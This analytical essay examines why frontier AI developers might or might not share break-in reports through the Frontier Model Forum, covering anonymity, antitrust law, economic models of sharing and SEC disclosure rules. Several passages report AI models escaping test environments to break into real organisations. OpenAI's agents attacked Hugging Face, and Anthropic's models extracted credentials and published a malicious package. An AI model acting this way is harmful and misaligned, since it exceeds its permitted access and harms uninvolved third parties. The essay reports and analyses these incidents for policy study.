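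The case is therefore good evidence for sharing exact attacker traces, but weaker evidence for naming victims. Hugging Face is not an FMF member and had already named itself, so it had no anonymity to lose by sharing evidence. OpenAI could also have identified it without the public notice, because the credentials showed whose systems they opened. OpenAI held the other half of the evidence because its own models had carried out the attack. It had detailed records and good reasons to help, whereas a hostile intruder would not help a victim cancel stolen credentials. FMF members would more often be comparing one victim's evidence with another's.

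Hugging Face would also have been hard to disguise, because the intruder came in through its system for processing datasets uploaded by users, and few companies run a similar system. Those that do would have needed to know that the intruder got in that way.

### What other companies could use

A general description can be enough if it includes the cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search the company began on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic went through 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. By the next day it had found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic needed no address, credential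 or victim's name for this search, only the knowledge that a developer's own tests could be the source of an attack. An unnamed source could have passed that on, though OpenAI's name probably made the warning harder to ignore.

Attacker traces, however, might have helped other companies very little. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes passages from Hugging Face's timeline describing an agent that rebuilt its tools each time it started in a fresh environment, so a file's fingerprint might never have turned up again. The agent also sent its commands through ordinary public services, using more than a hundred single-use addresses by noze's count. A company that blocked those services would also have blocked its own staff's legitimate work. The heavily redacted report would therefore allow almost no defence against an attacker like this.

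Descriptions of an attacker's behaviour stay useful for longer. Elastic, which sells security software, matched the stages of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Elastic has a commercial reason to call its rules relevant, but a rule for detecting a program that harvests cloud credentials works the same way whoever the first victim was.

### Which omissions lasted

Both companies left some names out of their accounts, and several became public within days. Hugging Face's timeline did not name the company hosting the outside system that the intruder used to launch the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the chief technology officer of Modal Labs confirmed the next day that the system belonged to a Modal customer. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*,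 adds that Hugging Face then updated its timeline to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. A company in Modal's position has a reason to speak up, because vague reports of a breach can look worse than the facts.

Hugging Face had also left out the name of the supplier whose software flaw OpenAI's models had exploited. A day later, OpenAI identified the software as JFrog's Artifactory. The connection was already partly public by then, because JFrog had fixed nine flaws on 27 July and credited eight of them to OpenAI researchers, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*. The victim in the invented report should therefore ask Quillstone not to credit the victim when it publishes a fix.

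Other omissions kept organisations anonymous. OpenAI still called the storage service "Organization 1" in its August report, and Axios did not name it either. Anthropic has not named its three victims, and it withheld most of the transcripts to protect them. These organisations belonged to a much larger pool of possible victims than an FMF member does. For example, one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found one it could break into.

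Readers of a redacted report also can't tell whether the missing parts matter. OpenAI dealt with this by letting outsiders see the material. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. An anonymous victim could offer its fellow members the same assurance, but it would have to reveal its identity to the outside reviewer.

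## What a rival can gain from a shared report, and what competition law allows

The five members that receive an intrusion report also compete with the company that sent it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google bid for many of the same corporate and government contracts, and Amazon and Microsoft sell other developers' models alongside their own. A recipient that works out who the victim was therefore learns something about a competitor as well as an attacker.

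### Commercial uses of an intrusion report

The full version of the invented report named a backup supplier, an unreleased coding model, that model's size and chips, and the alarm that failed. A rival could use all of these commercially.

| Detail | What a rival could do with it | Does it need the victim's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (Quillstone) | Press Quillstone for a discount while its reputation is weak | No |
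| Model's size and chips | Estimate what the model will cost to run, and set prices to undercut it | Yes |
| Unreleased coding model | Launch its own sooner, or sign customers to long contracts first | It helps |
| Security weakness | Raise the subject in a bid for the victim's customers | Yes |
| The remedy (a daily copying limit) | Adopt it without first suffering the break-in | No |

A rival probably does the most damage by using the report in a bid. A salesperson who isn't allowed to mention the break-in could still suggest that a customer ask every bidder whether an intruder has reached its model storage in the past year. The victim must then admit it, lie or decline to answer, while the rival can truthfully say no. The FMF's limits on use forbid this too, since someone in security must first have told someone in sales, but a single remark would be enough, and it would leave no trace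 and be hard to prove.

A rival can gain from a shared report without harming the victim. For example, Google becomes safer if it blocks the intruder's addresses. The victim may even benefit, because a thief who steals Google's weights could offer a cheap copy that takes customers from every developer. But the victim does lose if the report helps a rival win one of its contracts, or if the rival learns for free a defence that the victim paid to develop.

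### Free-riding

Economists began to model this choice when the US government was promoting ISACs two decades ago. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms that each want to protect one set of data. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to pass to the other. Firm 1 chooses its spending, x₁, to minimise

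P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here P₁ is the probability of a breach at firm 1, L₁ is the loss from a breach, x₂ is firm 2's spending and θ₂ is the fraction of its knowledge that firm 2 shares. More spending by either firm makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the other firm protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million without sharing, and both agree to share half of what they learn. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives knowledge worth about $3.3 million, so both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost.

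If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 receives nothing and goes back to spending $10 million. Half of the knowledge this produces still reaches firm 1, which now needs to spend only $5 million, so withholding saves it another $1.7 million. Firm 2 gains nothing by sharing and has no reason to continue. If it stops too, both firms are back to spending $10 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms choose freely, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm can do better by changing course alone) is no sharing.

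Gordon and colleagues reach this result even though sharing costs nothing in their model. The victim's reputation doesn't suffer, and a breach at one firm doesn't raise the other's profits. They chose the second assumption to study subtler obstacles, and they note that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has a further reason to withhold a warning. AI developers may well be in that position, since a customer who leaves one of them will probably go to another.

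The model fits research into defences better than it fits accounts of break-ins. In the model, a firm gains by withholding what it knows because the other firm must then spend more on security and so has more knowledge to share. But an account of a break-in is a by-product of the incident, and one member's silence would hardly change the security budgets of five other companies. Members would still be tempted to receive reports without sending any, but less than in the model.

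As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing organisation charge each member for the losses that other members suffer, less a fixed rebate, so that every firm would treat its partners' losses as its own. The organisation would have to verify every loss, and so would need to know about every break-in. A victim that wants to stay anonymous would therefore have to reveal itself to the organisation for the incentive to work.

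There was little evidence at the time of how companies actually behaved. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. The survey predates most current reporting laws and doesn't distinguish between free-riding and embarrassment as reasons for not reporting.

### When competition encourages sharing

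A second model, which includes customers, gives a more hopeful result. In Gal-Or and Ghose's *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), two firms selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then set their prices. Sharing has a "leakage cost": the more a firm tells others about its breaches, the more likely the news is to get out and drive customers away. Sharing also gives customers more confidence in the other firm's security, which raises demand for that firm's product.

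Despite this cost, a firm can benefit from helping a rival. A rival with stronger demand can charge more, which lets the firm that shared raise its own price too. Firms whose products are close substitutes have the most to gain because they suffer most from price wars. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore find that sharing increases with competition.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the leakage cost is αs², where s is how much the firm shares. For a given investment in security, t, the firm's best choice is then

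s = (b₂ × d × t) / (4 × α × b₁)

The ratio b₂/b₁ measures how easily customers can substitute one product for the other, from 0 for two local monopolies to 1 for identical products. The value d measures how strongly customers reward a firm for receiving its rival's information. If leaks become twice as costly, the firm shares half as much. If customers don't reward sharing, or react badly to it, the firm shares nothing.

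Gal-Or and Ghose assume that at full sharing the leakage cost outweighs the benefit, so firms never share everything. They find that larger firms share more, and that both firms share more when one commits first. The incentive to share weakens when shared knowledge lowers a rival's cost of serving each extra customer, because the rival is then likely to cut its prices.

The FMF's members are large companies, and their models are often close substitutes, which favours sharing. But customers know only that an exchange exists, not who contributes, so d is probably small. Leaks are also damaging, because a rumour about "an FMF member" points to only six companies. Some safety measures, such as filters that check each request for misuse, cost money every time someone uses the model, so a member that shares a cheaper filter lowers its rivals' unit costs. On balance, this model gives reason to expect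 some sharing among the six, but not of their most embarrassing incidents.

### A condition for sharing

With only two firms, the recipient always knows who sent a report, so neither model can capture the value of anonymity. A simple condition can. A victim that cares only about its own interests should share a report when

B > p × L + G

B is the benefit the victim expects, such as help with the intruder or better reports from others later. The probability that recipients identify the victim is p, and L is what the victim loses if they do. G is what rivals gain at the victim's expense even if they never learn its name.

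Suppose that B is $3 million, L is $10 million and G is $0.5 million, all invented amounts. The table below gives the expected cost of sharing, p × L + G, in millions of dollars, with p taken from the earlier table of clues.

| Clues in the report | 5 candidates | 100 candidates | 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| One | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two | 8.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Three | 10.1 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

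The victim shares a report if the cost is below $3 million, which is when p is below 25%. In a group of six, where recipients have five candidates, it shares a report with no clues but withholds a report with even one. With 100 candidates it can include two clues, and with 5,000 it can include all three. The benefit would have to exceed $10.1 million for the three-clue report to be worth sharing in the group of six.

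The benefit may be greater in a small group. The other five members run similar systems and probably face the same attackers, so their replies are more useful than those of 5,000 assorted companies. If they can tell who contributes, they may also notice a member that never does. But the benefit would have to be more than three times as great to offset the three clues.

The condition also assumes that the victim would stay unknown if it kept quiet. If a regulator is about to publish the incident, or the victim has already announced it, sharing adds little to the risk, and it adds nothing if everyone already knows who the victim is. The p in the formula is therefore the increase in the probability of identification that the report causes.

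### Why the targets of distillation didn't mind being known

In the clearest case of rivals sharing threat data through the FMF, everyone already knew who the victims were. The case concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A company can use distillation to reproduce some of a rival product's abilities at much lower cost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 6 April that the three firms were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation that violated their terms of service.

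OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had little anonymity left. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, recounts that OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek after it released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026, and Anthropic accused three Chinese firms that month. Outside experts had already alleged that DeepSeek distilled Google's Gemini model, so Google didn't need to speak first.

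Being a target of distillation also did little harm to the developers' reputations. Someone distilling a model can send it questions as an ordinary customer would, without breaking into anything, and only a good model is worth copying. Even unfriendly coverage did not criticise the developers' security. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) quotes Chinese state media, which took the story as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

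Each of the three companies also benefited from helping the others. A cheap model trained on Gemini's outputs can take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports an estimate by US authorities that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in revenue each year. In terms of the condition, B was large, the increase in p was close to zero, L was small, and a rival's better defences did the source little harm.

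A break-in at one company's model storage is the opposite in most of these respects. The victim may be the only company affected, outsiders may not know yet, and reporting the break-in reveals a failure of the victim's own security. The distillation case is good evidence that these rivals can work together through the FMF, but it gives little reason to expect them to report break-ins.

### What the US antitrust agencies said in 2014

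Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, because companies that know one another's prices and plans can more easily avoid competing. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, addressed companies whose lawyers had warned them against sharing threat data. Their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* says that antitrust should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

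The agencies said they would judge such sharing under the rule of reason, which means asking whether an arrangement harms competition overall instead of condemning it automatically. They look at why the companies share, what information the companies exchange, and whether the exchange is likely to raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation. Malware fingerprints and attackers' addresses are technical and have little to do with prices. The agencies worry about exchanges of current and future prices, costs, output and business plans.

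Their main precedent was a 2000 letter from the Justice Department to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that wanted energy companies to exchange security information, possibly including live attack data. The department didn't object, because participants would discuss only security, not prices, purchasing or future products, and would not recommend particular vendors.

Most of the invented report is safe by these standards, because the attacker's addresses, the stolen token and the slow copying are all technical details. The unreleased coding model is a future product, so a careful lawyer would remove its codename and anything about its release. A victim that wants to stay anonymous would remove these anyway. Antitrust law therefore gives a member very little reason to leave out how an intruder got in.

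Naming the supplier needs more care. The 2014 statement also cites a 1998 letter about fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, in which the Justice Department said it would be concerned if companies used that work to agree not to deal with certain suppliers. A member can probably warn the others about a flaw in Quillstone's tool, but if all six then agreed to drop Quillstone, they would take a much larger legal risk than if each decided for itself.

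The Justice Department has also considered TruSTAR, a CyberPoint International platform that collected incident reports without the senders' names. National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform* explains that the department saw little risk of price coordination because the data were highly technical and included no prices. The article notes that the reports also covered an attack's targets and context, so the department considered more than lists of network addresses. Because the department's reasons concerned the content of the reports, this precedent would give little protection to a member that removed its name from a report full of business plans.

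### Where distillation falls outside the easy cases

Information about distillation is harder to classify than a malware fingerprint. A company that wants to copy a model may spread its questions over thousands of accounts at several developers. To find it, the developers might need to compare account details, payment methods, volumes of use and the questions asked. Some of the accounts they compare will belong to legitimate customers, so the developers would be telling each other who buys from them, how much and for what purpose.

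FDD argues that the 2014 statement does not cover information that reveals business details or could affect prices, and that this has made AI firms cautious. It says they might be prosecuted for sharing large amounts of user data or other information that feeds into prices. Prosecution seems unlikely if the exchange is really about security, since the agencies consider its purpose. But nobody can be sure how the agencies would treat customer data, and companies can also face private lawsuits. The uncertainty probably affects how much detail firms share about accounts more than whether they share at all, since the three were already working together when Bloomberg reported on them.

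Members could reduce the risk by sharing only accounts they already have strong grounds to suspect, and by leaving out what those accounts paid. They could also ask an outside body to compare their lists and return only the matches.

### The withdrawn safety zone, tested on six firms

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission once had a numerical rule for pooled data. Under health-care guidelines they issued in 1996, hospitals and doctors could take part in a survey of prices or costs without fear of a challenge if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to combine figures from at least five contributors, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible for readers to work out any contributor's own figure. The agencies noted in 2014 that people had applied these guidelines outside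 health care too. Both agencies withdrew them in 2023.

A single intrusion report could never have qualified, because one company supplies all of it. A pooled statistic from the FMF might have, but six contributors are only one more than the minimum, so it would fail if two members didn't answer. The 25% limit is harder to meet. If the members counted 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 attempted intrusions in a quarter, the first company would account for 40% of the total. Leaving it out wouldn't help, because the next largest would then account for 33% of what remains.

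Statistics on successful break-ins would be the hardest to anonymise. If only one member had suffered any, its figures would make up the whole total, and the statistics would hide it no better than a report with its name removed. A recipient that contributed can also subtract its own figures, so the remainder comes from at most five other members.

The rule was a safe harbour, so a survey that didn't meet its thresholds was not necessarily illegal. It also covered prices and costs, which are more sensitive than counts of attacks. Its withdrawal therefore doesn't make sharing threat data unlawful. But it was one of the few official standards for how many contributors are needed to hide any one of them, and the six firms could meet it only under favourable conditions.

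### The guidance that is still missing

Companies have few newer rules to follow. The 2014 statement relied heavily on general guidelines for collaboration among competitors, which the agencies had issued in 2000. *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the agencies withdrew those guidelines in the final weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain, and the institute recommended safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

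The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several antitrust experts the Chamber consulted wanted safe harbours back, because lawyers can advise clients more easily when they can cite a clear line. Anthropic had also asked for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

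Congress put an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat data into a 2015 law, and has since considered going further. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI developers that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, welcomed a proposed bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. A separate bipartisan proposal would produce federal guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence (CyberScoop, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation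 attacks*).

### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 a much larger request overtook this narrow one, when some AI companies sought permission to agree on limits to how fast they develop new models. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned their sincerity in asking for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

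On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

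The suit concerns the pace of development, not threat data, and agreeing to build less is much closer to what antitrust law forbids than sharing a list of attackers' addresses. The suit may still make lawyers at these companies more cautious about any private exchange with rivals. Three of the four defendants are FMF members, and the plaintiffs based their claim on public statements, which suggests it takes little to prompt a lawsuit.

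For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most of those who answered thought existing law was adequate and opposed a formal exemption, but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that some industries had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting the agencies weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all, and at least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber published only selected answers, without names or a count, so the survey shows a range of expert opinion but not how many experts hold each view.

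The panel addressed agreements to delay products, which raise a harder antitrust question than threat sharing does. If ordinary antitrust analysis can deal with those agreements, it should have less trouble with reports of stolen credentials. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies already have several legal routes to joint safety work.

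Several of the Chamber's experts recommended one such route, the business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a company's specific plan. The FMF could ask for a letter that covers distillation data, including which customer details members may exchange. But the department publishes these letters, so the FMF would have to publicly describe an exchange whose terms it has so far kept private.

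## What being named costs with customers, investors and courts

If rivals recognise the victim of a break-in, it may lose a few bids. It stands to lose much more if one of them passes the name on, because customers, investors, lawyers, regulators and the victim's own staff can then react.

### Who reacts, and to what

Business customers mainly want to know whether the intruder reached their data. If the intruder took only model weights, customers have lost nothing, but they may wonder what else the developer failed to protect. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might respond to a different kind of bad news, its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, by delaying purchases, dropping them or demanding extra protection in their contracts (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

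Investors in a listed company can sell within minutes of learning about a breach, but in a private company the financial cost usually becomes clear at the next funding round or sale. In 2017, Verizon cut its offer for Yahoo's internet business by $350 million, about 7%, after Yahoo disclosed two huge data breaches.

The risk of a lawsuit depends on who suffered harm. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) studied about 230 US federal suits and found that a company's odds of being sued were 3.5 times higher when individuals had lost money. A theft of model weights takes no money from consumers, so an AI developer probably has more to fear from shareholders, who can claim that it misled them about its security.

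Regulators and legislators can keep a breach in the news long after investors have lost interest. In April 2024 a US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented hackers linked to China from breaking into its customers' email in 2023. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and in June Congress questioned the company's president.

Staff often learn of a break-in before outsiders do, so they can lose confidence in management, as happened at OpenAI, even if the company is never publicly named.

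### What breach announcements do to share prices

Economists usually measure investors' reaction with an event study, which compares a share's return after the news with the return it would normally have had. The difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's actual return and Rₘ is the market's return on the same day. Researchers estimate α and β from the share's behaviour over the preceding months. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, meaning the share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of the announcement and the share falls 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.7%.

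*The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) examined 43 breaches from 1995 to 2000. Share prices fell by about 5% when intruders had reached confidential information, but did not clearly react otherwise. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a drop of about 0.6% across 79 breaches, and the drop faded within days.

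More recent work mostly confirms that the average effect is small. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) covers several hundred breaches and puts the average loss below 0.3%. Apart from a few catastrophic cases, the gap between breached companies and similar ones closed within days. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) covers attacks on US companies between 2005 and 2017. Shares lost about 1% over three days when attackers took consumers' financial information, and very little when they didn't. After the more serious attacks, sales also grew more slowly at large firms and retailers, so customers may react for longer than investors.

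### Why the averages transfer poorly to AI developers

Most of the breaches in these samples exposed customer records at companies such as retailers and banks. None involved the theft of a frontier model. The damage from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them, and investors would have to guess at that on the day the theft was announced.

The effect on the six FMF members is also hard to study through share prices. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI, so a break-in at an AI team might barely move their prices. OpenAI has no listed shares. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, when they opened 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Two weeks of trading is far too short to estimate a normal return, and swings of that size would hide an effect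 of 0.3%.

But a small percentage of a very large company is a lot of money. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) gives a value at which a fall of 0.3% would cost shareholders $4.5 billion. The earlier condition for sharing included only an invented loss of $10 million if the other members identified the victim. With the wider loss added, it becomes

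B > p × (L₁ + r × L₂) + G

L₁ is the loss when rivals recognise the victim, r is the chance that the name then leaves the group, and L₂ is the loss if it does. As before, B is the benefit of sharing, p is the probability of identification and G is the rivals' gain at the victim's expense. Suppose L₁ is $10 million, L₂ is $4.5 billion and r is 1%. The possible leak adds $45 million to the expected loss from identification. Even if a report contains no clues, each recipient has a 20% chance of guessing the victim, so the possible leak raises the report's expected cost from $2.5 million to $11.5 million, and a benefit of $3 million no longer justifies sending it.

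This probably overstates the cost. If the share price recovers within days, only shareholders who sold in the meantime lose money. Still, a developer's lawyers may worry more about the small chance of a catastrophic case than about the average one.

### OpenAI's silence in 2023

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where staff discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The public learned of this in July 2024, when Metz reported it in the *New York Times* article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

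OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not inform the FBI. They did not tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

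Both reasons concern OpenAI's customers and the government, not what other AI developers could have learned, such as how the intruder got into the messaging systems. The Frontier Model Forum did not yet exist, so OpenAI had no established channel for telling other developers. They also could not check the judgement that the intruder was acting alone, which might have changed if one of them had seen the same person.

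The visible harm was inside the company, where some employees worried that a foreign government could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on the safety of future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for leaking other information. He called the firing politically motivated, while OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it.

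Investors showed no sign of minding. In October 2024, three months after the story came out, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. On this evidence, staying silent did little commercial harm, at least to a private company whose intruder had taken no customer data. But the growth of OpenAI's business could easily have hidden a loss of a few per cent.

### What a stock-market listing changes

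A listed company has less freedom to stay silent. Since December 2023, listed US companies have had to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce major events. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If it is, the company must file within four business days of that decision.

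A company can postpone a filing on national-security grounds only if the US Attorney General tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The initial delay is up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 days and, in extraordinary national-security cases, by a final 60. A foreign government's theft of a frontier model might qualify.

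An Item 1.05 filing is of little use to other defenders. It names the victim and must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. But it can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response, including those that recipients of an FMF report would want, such as the attacker's addresses and the weakness that let the intruder in.

Microsoft made such a filing in January 2024, a week after discovering that Russian state hackers had read some of its senior leaders' email. Five days after the filing, its market value passed $3 trillion for the first time. Naming itself did the company little apparent harm, but it had reported no material effect on its operations, and investors might have reacted differently to a theft of its most valuable technology.

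When an incident is clearly material, the victim's name will be public within days under the rule anyway, so an early report to the other FMF members adds little to the risk of exposure. Most incidents are less clear-cut. A victim that is still deciding whether a break-in is material may not want to tell five rivals in writing that it is serious, because a shareholder's lawyer could later use the document to argue that the company had already judged the break-in material.

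Sharing with members that are also shareholders, as Amazon and Google are in Anthropic, raises another legal question. Regulation FD, a US rule, restricts listed companies from giving important information to selected investors, including shareholders who are likely to trade on it, before everyone else. It exempts recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so it matters whether the FMF's unpublished agreement includes that commitment. SEC staff said in June 2024 that Item 1.05 does not stop a company from privately telling others more than it has put in its filing.

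Hiding a problem can also be expensive. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private details of up to 500,000 users. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company said nothing until the *Wall Street Journal* reported the flaw that October. Shareholders sued because Alphabet had told them in the meantime that its risks had not materially changed. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case, even though Google had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

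The SEC has been looking for ways to reduce companies' paperwork, but none of the proposals that the law firm WilmerHale (2026) listed in July would change Item 1.05. One idea described by Mondaq would simplify Item 106, a separate requirement that companies explain how they manage cybersecurity in general.

### Anthropic after its 2026 filings

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), raised $81.3 billion. It is now subject to Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, which requires companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI is the only Frontier Model Forum member still outside the rule. The four members that were already listed could often argue that a break-in at one AI team was too small to matter to the whole company. Anthropic would find it hard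 to argue this about a break-in at its model storage, because the models are its business.

The sale of shares added another legal risk. Buyers can sue if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or left out something important, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If Anthropic now found an intruder who had been in its systems since September, the dates would matter to those buyers as well as to other defenders, and lawyers would have a new reason to remove the dates from a threat report.

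ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour of the company's models "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Disclosing that this has already happened is legally useful. In October 2024 the SEC fined Unisys, an IT company, $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had already got in. But Anthropic's statement is about people or models getting round safeguards, not intruders in the company's network.

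Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that its models write much of its code and could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings are general, and the passages quoted in the press don't describe any particular break-in.

Two security lapses became public earlier in 2026, while Anthropic was still private. In the first, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap*, a badly configured website system exposed details of the unreleased Mythos model, and Anthropic blamed human error. In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, citing a source and documents, that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Under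 the rule that now applies, Anthropic would have to decide whether such access was material, and reasonable lawyers could disagree.

The State of AI argued that Anthropic's candour had been free while the company was private and was "about to acquire a price". Blunt warnings would give lawyers and short sellers (investors who profit when a share falls) a document to quote, while bland ones would contradict what the company's own researchers say in public. Anthropic's managers have some protection because a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Angry shareholders therefore can't easily remove them, but can still sell their shares or sue.

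### How people received two voluntary disclosures

Hugging Face announced its own break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and press criticism fell mostly on OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reported a security researcher's view that OpenAI had failed to contain its models. According to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), a former OpenAI board member and one of its co-founders were among those calling for a fuller account.

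Few victims could count on similar treatment. Hugging Face was easy to sympathise with because its attacker turned out to be a much larger company's runaway software. A developer that lost its weights because a contractor's access never expired would have no such culprit for people to blame instead.

Anthropic's report of 30 July was a different sort of disclosure, because it described break-ins by the company's own models during cybersecurity tests rather than attacks on the company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. In the most serious of the three incidents, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

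Anthropic published four business days after finding the incidents, which is as long as Item 1.05, the disclosure rule for cyber incidents, would have allowed. The rule would probably not have applied even to a listed company, because it covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. An AI developer can therefore break into someone else's network without triggering the rule, although other securities rules might still require the developer to tell investors.

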